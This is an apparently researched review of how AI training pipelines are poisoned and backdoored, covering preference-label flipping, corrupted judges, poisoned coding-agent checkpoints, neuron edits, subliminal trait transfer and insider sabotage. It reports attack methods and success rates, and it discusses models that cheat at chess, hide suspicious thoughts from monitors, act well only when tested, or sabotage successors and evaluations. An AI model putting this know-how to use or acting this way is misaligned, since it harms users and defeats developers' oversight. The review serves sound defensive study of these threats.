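| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Good or bad mentions of a chosen name | New pairs amounting to 1% or 4.6% of the original data | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5% of labels flipped, no text changed | 73.1% of answers longer than the clean model's |

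Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over three rounds of training and ended up in at least 10 percent of cases. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model praised the target in reply to nearly every prompt, even irrelevant ones, so any tester would notice the attack. These figures count only the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest among several samples. A single answer sampled without this ranking would probably contain the mention less often.

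Their attacker had a large advantage over Rando and Tramèr's because it could write the preferred answers, which the developer then used for fine-tuning as well as for the reward model. The chat model therefore learned to produce the planted mentions before reinforcement learning began, giving the reward model many examples to reward. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3 percent of the time. In a simulation with a clean reward model, answers with the planted mention rarely ranked first until most of the candidates contained it. The team therefore recommends getting the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources.

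Wang and colleagues changed no text, but they assumed that the attacker could search the whole dataset and pick the most useful labels to flip. With less careful choices, only 57.1 percent of answers were longer than the clean model's, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Longer answers were also an easy goal for reinforcement learning, because answers already vary in length and the reward model can favor the longer ones from the first step. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens, while the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4 to 9.9 percent. In another test, they flipped labels to favor exclamation marks, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent.

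### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). Both answers in each comparison are already in the data, so the model no longer has to produce the bad one itself during training. Anyone who could tamper with the labels before still can.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same Anthropic dataset. When they chose pairs at random, they still had to poison 4 to 5 percent of them. But when they used a cleanly trained copy of the model to find the most influential pairs, poisoning 0.5 percent had a similar effect. After five passes through the data, a Llama model's answers scored 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, as rated by GPT-4, with 0.5 percent of pairs chosen this way and poisoned, and 3.43 with 4 percent chosen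 at random.

So DPO is vulnerable mostly because choosing examples carefully helps the attacker a lot. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr found that picking the most harmful conversations barely helped against a reward model. To choose well, the attacker also needs to know the victim's model, because the influential pairs for Llama overlapped almost not at all with those for two other models. Without a trigger, the attack required far more poisoned data, about 25 percent of the dataset even with careful selection.

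The mathematics of DPO helps explain why some labels matter more than others. Let m be the model's margin in favor of answer A over answer B, measured relative to the starting model. The training error is −log σ(m) if the label favors A and −log σ(−m) if it favors B, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's formula. Subtracting one from the other gives

−log σ(−m) − (−log σ(m)) = m

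Flipping the label therefore adds exactly m to the error. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that in a simplified model, where m changes linearly with the weights, each flipped label pushes training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount. An attacker can calculate these pushes before training and combine the most useful ones. A defender can do the same calculation, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes dropping the most influential pairs or giving them less weight.

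A backdoor trigger can be ordinary language rather than an odd string that a filter might catch. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, planted a backdoor triggered by violent requests written in an angry tone. They poisoned 1 percent of the preference data with 100 varied angry phrases. A Llama model with 8 billion weights then gave harmful answers to 71.7 percent of violent requests with angry phrases it had never seen. The rate on such requests was 47.8 percent when the trigger used in training was a single rare string. The poisoned model also gave harmful answers in about 24 percent of tests on normal inputs, so it wasn't especially safe even without the trigger.

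Dutta and colleagues also tried the older method with a separate reward model. In a Google model with 2 billion weights, the rate at 1 percent poison was 57.3 percent, compared with 61.7 percent under DPO. Rando and Tramèr needed 5 percent poison, which would suggest a much larger gap. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because Dutta and colleagues used smaller models and their attack covered only violent requests.

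Other tests found weaker effects. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10 percent of the DPO pairs made a Pythia model express the planted opinion in 30 percent of triggered tests, and a Qwen model in only 7 percent. The models had learned to assign higher probability to the attacker's answers than to the alternatives, but they seldom generated such answers. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that the effect grew steadily with the logarithm of the poison rate and that larger models were not consistently safer.

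### Labels written by another model

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model, called a judge, compare the answers. The judge follows a rubric, a written list of what makes an answer good. Anyone who can edit the rubric can change thousands of labels at once.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rubric edits that sounded reasonable and preserved the judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark but lowered it on a different set of questions. The edits cut accuracy on those questions by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and 27.9 percent for harmlessness. Models trained with DPO on the resulting labels picked up the same faults. Anyone who approves a rubric change should therefore test it on the kind of questions the judge will label, because the problem may not show up in the rubric's text or on a benchmark.

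An attacker could also corrupt the judge. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1 percent of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to the attacker's model. With 10 percent poisoned, judges that screen for toxic prompts classified 89 percent of those prompts as harmless. The experiments measured the judges' verdicts but did not use them to train a chat model.

Labels from a biased judge can even pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers and had a judge, instructed to love a certain animal, choose among them. After training on these choices, the model favored that animal more, though the effect was small and uneven. The judge and the trained model were copies of the same model. The researchers also computed the choices from the judge's internal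 probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict, which probably made the signal cleaner.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer through a judge's scores in reinforcement learning, but not when the judge was built on a different model from the one being trained. Using a judge from a different family might therefore help, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can choose which pairs go into the dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how pairs selected from an ordinary preference dataset using one model can give a trait, including a malicious persona, to other kinds of models.

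### Thumbs-up clicks

When a company trains on its users' ratings, anyone with an account can contribute labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't edit what the model wrote. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes stated a false claim, and upvoted the answer when it did.

With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, a model with 7 billion weights chose false statements about an invented animal in 51 to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent. But when asked directly what the animal was, it gave its old answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, only 16 percent of open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, appearing in 60 percent of open-ended coding answers with 200 poisoned ratings. As with web pages, the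 absolute number of poisoned examples seemed to matter most. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones raised the rate of false multiple-choice answers from 34 to 73 percent.

These results came from one training method for thumbs-up data. With DPO, the paper reports only 11 percent for the invented animal in multiple choice and 5 percent in open-ended answers. The experiments also left out any steps a company takes to remove suspicious accounts, cap the ratings from one user or discard strange prompts. One person can probably influence a small model trained on unfiltered ratings, but nobody has shown this for a commercial chatbot.

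### Graders and training environments

When a program checks the answers, the people who write the tasks, answer keys and checking programs take over the raters' role. Protecting the checking program alone isn't enough. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without changing the checking program, using about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2 percent of the training set.

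Agents train in environments, which combine a task, a simulated computer and a way to score the result. Someone who sells environments could build in a reward for an unwanted action. Published experiments have tested only related situations. *Bait* (2026) studies companies that train models for customers. The customer supplies the environment and the reward, and can use them to make the provider's model harmful. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker has already poisoned the starting model and runs an outside server that the model contacts during training. The server's replies can shape the model's behavior even though the attacker can't tamper with the training data, the reward or the code.

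Developers also make their own environments, too many for people to build by hand. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has AI agents build them and checks their quality on an internal platform. Anyone who could influence those agents or the checks could affect many environments at once.

### Honest mistakes

Bad feedback doesn't need an attacker. If users tend to upvote answers that flatter them, the reward model learns

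r(p, flattering) > r(p, candid)

and reinforcement learning produces a flatterer. Hillel and colleagues point to OpenAI's own account of this problem, known as sycophancy, in GPT-4o in April 2025. The calculation is the same as in a deliberate attack, because a label records a choice and not the reason for it. Baumgärtner and colleagues make the connection from the other side. They describe their attack as a deliberate version of reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

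Graders have the same problem. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes how leaked solutions and weak checking programs can let an agent earn reward by cheating. The model's developers removed solutions from the environments, blocked access to outside copies and excluded confirmed cheating from the training data. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes testing every task before training starts to confirm that two honest solutions earn full marks and a set of scripted cheats earn nothing. This would expose a careless supplier's mistakes. It would also expose a shortcut planted by a dishonest supplier if one of the scripted cheats happened to match it.

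Deliberate corruption of preference labels can be harder for testers to find than the bias of honest raters. Honest raters who prefer flattery prefer it on most subjects, so the fault shows up in everyday use. An attacker can corrupt only the labels for examples that contain a trigger, which leaves every ordinary answer unchanged. The remedies also differ, because access controls can keep an outsider from flipping labels but don't change what honest raters prefer.

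## What does a model inherit from a compromised base model or teacher model?

Few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model, so most developers build on an existing one. They can download a checkpoint and train it further, so their model starts with all of the checkpoint's weights. Or they can train their own model, called the student, on text written by an existing model, called the teacher. This second method, known as distillation, copies no weights, but the student can still pick up the teacher's faults.

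### Harmful code in the file, harmful behavior in the weights

One danger of a downloaded checkpoint is that some file formats for weights, such as Python's pickle, can contain program instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. A scanner can search for these instructions, much as antivirus software does. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, which leaves no room for instructions.

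A cooking assistant's preference for turnips is stored in the model's weights, not in an instruction of this kind, so a file scanner can't detect it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a valid signature on the file doesn't show that the model behaves safely either.

### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, warned in the post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of the post's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of such checkpoints.

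A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. The team fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on a user's own computer. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, the model issued one of three harmful commands, which deleted the user's work, leaked every command the user typed, or let an attacker connect to the machine.

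The team added poisoned recordings to a training set of about 2,400 recordings of correctly solved programming tasks. They tested the agents on five well-known code repositories that were not in the training data. With 600 poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded in 33 to 63 percent of runs, depending on the model and the command. With 1,200, it succeeded in 84 to 95 percent. With 240 or fewer, it never succeeded on these repositories, although it sometimes did on tasks resembling the training data. An outsider could hardly supply such a large share of someone else's training set, but a person who publishes a checkpoint controls all of its training and can add as many poisoned recordings as they like.

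The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which might deter users, so the team added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows average scores on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of the attack that leaks commands.

| Model and measure | Original | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
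| 4 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion weights, attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion weights, attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. The smaller model did recover, and it beat the original on one benchmark. The larger model recovered only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded, so a careful user might notice that it was worse than the official release. The backdoor hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but the attacker chose this training and it lasted at most 22 steps. A customer's own, longer training might weaken the backdoor more.

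Testers could miss a backdoor completely if they examine a checkpoint in a different harness from the one they will use. The team made the poisoned recordings with Anthropic's Claude Code harness, where the smaller model's backdoor worked in 97 percent of runs. In OpenAI's Codex, it worked in 37 percent. The team could also make the backdoor depend on a tool that only one harness offers, and then it never worked without that tool.

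The backdoor also depended on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. When the team left these mentions out of the training data, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1 percent or less. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could have caught this attack, but the paper cites other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

### Changing a few neurons

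An attacker with write access to a checkpoint may not need to train it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, another Microsoft team (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They chose neurons that had almost no effect on the model's normal output and made them produce a command when the trigger appeared. Anthropic's Claude Code had come up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

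In a model with 8 billion weights, the team changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example recordings to set them. The model then produced the planted command in 98.8 percent of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. The paper calls a larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, "equally vulnerable", but the attack worked on that model in 51 percent of tests with 23 examples and in 83.7 percent with about 2,400.

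A company that trains its own models is also exposed, because an insider or intruder could make this change shortly before deployment. But the edit is easier to find than a backdoor from poisoned training. This method changes a few weights by a lot, while fine-tuning changes many slightly, so the edit stands out when someone compares the file with the original. One of the researchers said that reliable detection requires this comparison (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the original. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

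### A backdoor for under $100

In July 2026, news spread that someone had corrupted an open model for less than $100. A Russian news article, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), traces the story to the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear. According to the article, she first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when told to go back to the old one. The article links to her post on X for this test. She then used ten training examples to make the model write code with a flaw that let an attacker run commands. The work took about an hour, and the flaw also appeared in code for subjects the examples hadn't covered.

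The experiment suggests that an attack requires little money or expertise, but it is hard to compare with the other experiments. Antipov gives neither the model's name nor a success rate. The article calls the change a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and a model that always writes flawed code is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered. The ten examples also can't be compared with the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment, which had to work while scattered among billions of tokens of clean text.

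### Agents trained on recordings of other agents

Companies often train a small agent on recordings of a more capable "teacher" agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to corrupt this process. An attacker can sell or publish poisoned recordings, release a backdoored base model, or tamper with the websites and tools the teacher uses during recording. In most experiments, the planted behavior was to send private information to the attacker's server.

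The team again found a threshold when they poisoned recordings. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 4,000 recordings of customer service work. When the model attempted each task once, the attack never worked with 40 poisoned recordings, worked 1 percent of the time with 80, and worked 97 percent of the time with 100. For an agent that browses websites, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225 among 45,000. With about 450, the attack worked 99 percent of the time.

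To test the backdoored base model, the team fine-tuned already backdoored agents on clean data only. The attack still worked more than 90 percent of the time in customer service tasks and every time on websites. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues tested survived much less well, with its success rate falling to 20 percent or less after clean fine-tuning. One likely reason for the difference is that the original poisoning was heavy, with poisoned examples making up a quarter to a half of the data. The customer service agents also trained on at most 5,000 clean examples.

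An attacker can tamper with the teacher's surroundings without access to the company's data. Suppose a company records a capable agent as it orders ingredients from online shops. The turnip enthusiast owns one of the shops and hides an instruction on its pages to add turnips to every basket. The agent obeys, and the company saves the session as a good example, so a trick that would otherwise have affected a single order becomes part of the training data.

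| Task | Poisoned recordings | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 200 (5%) | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 1,242 (2.3%) | 41% | 91.7% |

The column for success before training is an important control because the team used the hidden instructions themselves as the trigger, and an untrained agent might have followed them anyway. It sometimes did, but training on the recordings made the agent do so far more often. The web recordings had also passed two checks by other language models, one that described each recording's goal and one that judged its quality. A dedicated safety filter caught 69 percent of the poisoned web recordings, which would still have left several hundred.

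Later reinforcement learning did not stop the attack. Over three rounds on 200 clean tasks, the customer service agent's task success rose from 35 to 45 percent, while the attack's success rate stayed at almost 100 percent. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent could earn it while also leaking the customer's address.

### Subliminal learning

Poisoned recordings contain the bad action, so a careful reader could find it. But in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher's text even when the text is unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

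*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

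A preference for owls passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. These two controls show that the numbers don't simply contain a coded message that any model can read. Later work cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that paraphrasing the data also destroyed the effect.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the models need a common starting point. A simplified version runs as follows. Let θ be the weights that student and teacher started from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquired the trait, where Δ is small. For any prompt, let J be the matrix that describes how the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step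 changes its weights by

η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. Imitating the teacher's lists of numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights or leaves it where it was, and the student can acquire the trait in the process. If the student starts from different weights, Δ is no longer the difference between the two models, and the argument fails. Even if both models start from the same weights, the theorem covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the trait.

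The teacher in the cat experiment has a special prompt but unchanged weights. According to work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector. Other researchers found that most of the signal comes from the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

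### What passes from teacher to student, and when

Cloud and colleagues list the simplicity of the traits they tested, such as a harmless love of owls, as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tests more complex traits. In one experiment, the researchers trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

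In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on numbers generated by that teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games, so training on numbers alone did not explain the increase.

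In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, which is usually all that someone who buys a dataset gets. A related text-only version of the French experiment needed 4.5 million lists of numbers instead of 90,000. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports the same difference for general misalignment. A misaligned teacher affected students even after a filter had removed its misaligned answers, but the effect was weaker when the students trained on text alone.

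Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

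Their title is still too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. The dependence on the prompt also does little to reassure a developer whose product always uses the same prompt. A test for the teacher's exact trait can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, and some of Nief's students preferred wolverines when their teacher preferred wolves.

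### One compromise, many descendants

Zeng and colleagues note that people who download a model often get a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a blend of several models. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore reach users who have never heard of it. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised base model or data collection system could affect thousands of products, because many developers rely on the same few suppliers.

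How much a descendant inherits depends on what its developer reuses. If a company starts each new version from the last one's checkpoint and also trains it on the last one's output, problems can pass through both the weights and the data, and the two versions share the starting point that subliminal learning needs. Pretraining the new version from scratch removes that shared starting point, but the new version can still learn mistakes that are visible in the old one's output. In the web-browsing experiment, a teacher with 70 billion weights passed its bad behavior to a student with 8 billion because the training recordings explicitly demonstrated that behavior.

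Subliminal traits may also fade over several generations. If each student kept about a quarter of its teacher's behavior, roughly as happened in the French experiment, only 1 or 2 percent would remain after three generations. A backdoor in a reused checkpoint doesn't have to fade, because the copy starts out identical to the original.

As with judges of preference data, choosing a teacher from a different model family should stop most subliminal transfer, but not an attacker who selects the training examples. It also doesn't remove recordings of bad actions, so a developer still has to screen for them.

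A developer who learns that an old model was compromised has to find every later model that started from its weights or trained on its output. A copy of a synthetic dataset isn't enough to trace its source, because a list of numbers, for example, looks the same whichever model wrote it. The developer also needs a record of which model and version generated the data, and with what system prompt.

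## What can insiders change, and which insiders matter?

An insider is any person or AI agent that a developer has authorized to work on part of its training pipeline. If the turnip enthusiast worked at the cooking company and had write access to its private post-training data, they could add examples directly instead of publishing 300 web pages and hoping that the crawler found them. Souly and colleagues found that fewer than a hundred examples can be enough at this stage. Poison added this late is also more likely to last, because the model has less training on clean data afterward that might weaken it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

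Insiders can also find out what the filters reject. An outsider has to publish far more poisoned data than the attack needs, because the filters will remove most of it. An insider can run drafts through the filters first and use only those that pass. An insider could also corrupt the filters' training data so that they let through poisoned data published by an outside accomplice.

Finally, engineers change data, reward code and training settings every day, so a harmful change can look like normal work. Unwanted changes can easily get through by mistake. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning at least twice, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the reasoning that monitors check. An employee who did this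 on purpose could plausibly call it an accident.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider disrupting AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance told staff in a notice on November 5, 2024, that an intern had written and altered code to attack a research team's training runs that June and July. It said he was angry about how the team shared its resources. According to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, the company had dismissed him in August 2024 and informed his university.

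Rumors on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), and others claimed that the attack had hit more than 8,000 chips. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology) in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company also said the attack affected no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

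ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The first court rejected both demands but ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

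That month Tian gave his own account in a podcast, and former colleagues circulated a document disputing it. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two versions, both of which also differ from the company's.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five interventions in about ten days | Four months |
| Method | Wrote and altered code | Used a program written by GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs | Altered the code that loads data, and other parts of training |
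| What it affected | A research project, but no official projects | The other intern's experiments | A research project on up to 100 chips, then a larger video-generation project |

Tian denies that he wanted more computing power. He says the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs, and that he retaliated after complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing.

According to the colleagues' document, the failures were intermittent, and the team spent months checking hardware, data and settings. On July 30 a team member found altered code on one machine by chance. Login records showed only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found files in his directory that appeared to interfere with data sampling and weight updates during training. The document also states he had taken part in meetings about the cause of the failures. Three people who worked on the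 video project vouch for the document under their own names, but neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to its new claims when the article appeared.

All three accounts describe sabotage, in which the code stopped or spoiled training runs. None describes subversion, in which the code would have added a hidden behavior that served someone's interests. The team noticed the failures, but if the document is right, it took months to find out that a person was causing them. Subversion would probably have lasted longer, since a poisoned model that trained smoothly would have given nobody a reason to inspect that machine.

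In a second Chinese case, an engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and must pay his company about 204,000 yuan. Sina News (August 2026) called the case Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. According to DoNews' machine-written summary, *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, he logged in to a retired group of servers without permission in September 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of training data. The summary calls the deletion accidental, which is hard to reconcile with the conviction, so his motive is unclear.

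### Employees, contractors and recruits

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attackers who might corrupt a leading AI model. They consider states the most likely attackers, and rate both insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, though they expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They expect misaligned AI agents to become capable of such attacks soon. They leave out ordinary criminals because theft and ransom pay better than corrupting a model. The categories overlap, since a state can recruit an employee and an AI agent may already have an employee's access.

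| Insider | What they can usually change | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Training code, data, filters, checkpoints | Colleagues' reviews, logs, the law |
| Contractors | Labels, tasks, answer keys, recordings | Narrow access, checks on delivered data |
| Staff working for a foreign state | Whatever their job allows | The same controls, plus the state's fear of exposure |
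| Executives | Whatever they can order others to change | Staff who refuse or report it, the board |
| AI agents | Code, synthetic data, training environments, tests | Permissions, monitoring, human review |

Engineers and researchers have the most direct access, and a junior engineer's changes attract less attention than an executive's orders. The law may not deter them much. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case testing whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model using legitimate access. Tian's dismissal did not end his career either, and his new AI company has raised nearly $30 million.

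Contractors usually see only a small part of the pipeline, but a vendor that supplies a complete set of preference labels could corrupt enough of them to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine purchased data especially closely, and note that vendors still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

An employee who starts working for a foreign state, willingly or under threat, keeps the same access, but specialists can now tell them which change to make and how to disguise it. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. It wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

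A foreign link can be hard to prove even after an insider is caught. In August 2026 a US judge overturned the economic espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that his convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. Ding took information and did not alter a model, so his case shows that insiders can get past a large company's security, but not that states are using them to tamper with training.

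### Why executives are the hard case

Controls on ordinary employees depend on someone above them wanting the rules enforced. An executive can order an exception, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review changes. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls directly. An engineer who receives such an order may reasonably believe it is authorized, and the change will be logged as approved.

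An executive may have the authority to order a change in how a model discusses politics. Companies set such policies openly, just as newspapers set editorial policies. But if an executive has a model secretly favor their own interests, the secrecy breaks the pipeline's integrity. A reviewer who sees only a batch of new training examples may not be able to tell whether they serve an open policy or a secret one.

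Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sudden jump in AI capability, when control of one company's models might bring great political or economic power. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what leaders do when nobody holds them accountable. These examples show a limit on executives, who usually need other people to carry out a scheme. A chief executive who can't poison a dataset alone needs an engineer, and the engineer may refuse or talk to a journalist. That protection disappears if an AI agent can do the work and obeys the order.

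### AI agents as insiders

AI agents already do much of the work that engineers need access for. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which reports on a securities filing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

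A model with aims of its own could use this access to pass them on to its successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists several ways to do this. The model could poison the synthetic text, training environments or safety data that it helps produce, or corrupt the training code or the models that grade answers. It could also tamper with evaluations to hide the successor's faults.

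An agent can also be dangerous without aims of its own. If a developer used a backdoored coding agent, like those Syros and colleagues built, to work on its training code, whoever planted the backdoor would gain an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

Requiring a second employee to approve a change makes tampering much harder, because two employees rarely share the same hidden motive. A second approval may add little protection when an AI agent writes the change and another copy of the same model approves it, since both copies have the same weights and may have the same fault.

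The same guide assesses both people and AI agents by their means, motive and opportunity. It predicts that the argument that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. A model's motives are hard to measure because some models behave well only when they think someone is testing them. Opportunity depends on details that the share of AI-written code doesn't reveal, such as how much of that code goes into use without human review and whether agents can expand their own permissions.

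Developers take this route seriously in their own documents. Anthropic's scaling policy includes "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" among its thresholds, and the company trains deliberately misaligned models to check whether its monitoring catches them. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that hold up against both malicious insiders and misaligned models. In early 2026, Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 judged the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. By the company's later estimate, Claude led less than 1 percent of its research at that time. That share rose to 26 percent in six months, which gave its models many more opportunities for sabotage, so the early judgment is weak evidence about the risk now.

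### How likely is each threat?

The confirmed cases involve employees who disrupted training, deleted data or stole secrets. None involves a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a model's weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because crashes and missing files attract attention and a working backdoor does not. Suppose that each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public. The chance that k independent attacks all stay hidden is

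(1 − d)^k

The chance that five such attacks would all stay hidden is 3 percent if half of such attacks become public, and 59 percent if one in ten do.

The value of d is unknown but may be low. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a multi-year US intelligence research program on detecting backdoors. They conclude that traditional detection methods don't work on today's large language models. They also found that models can develop weaknesses resembling backdoors by accident, so even a developer who discovered one might not be able to show that anyone had planted it.

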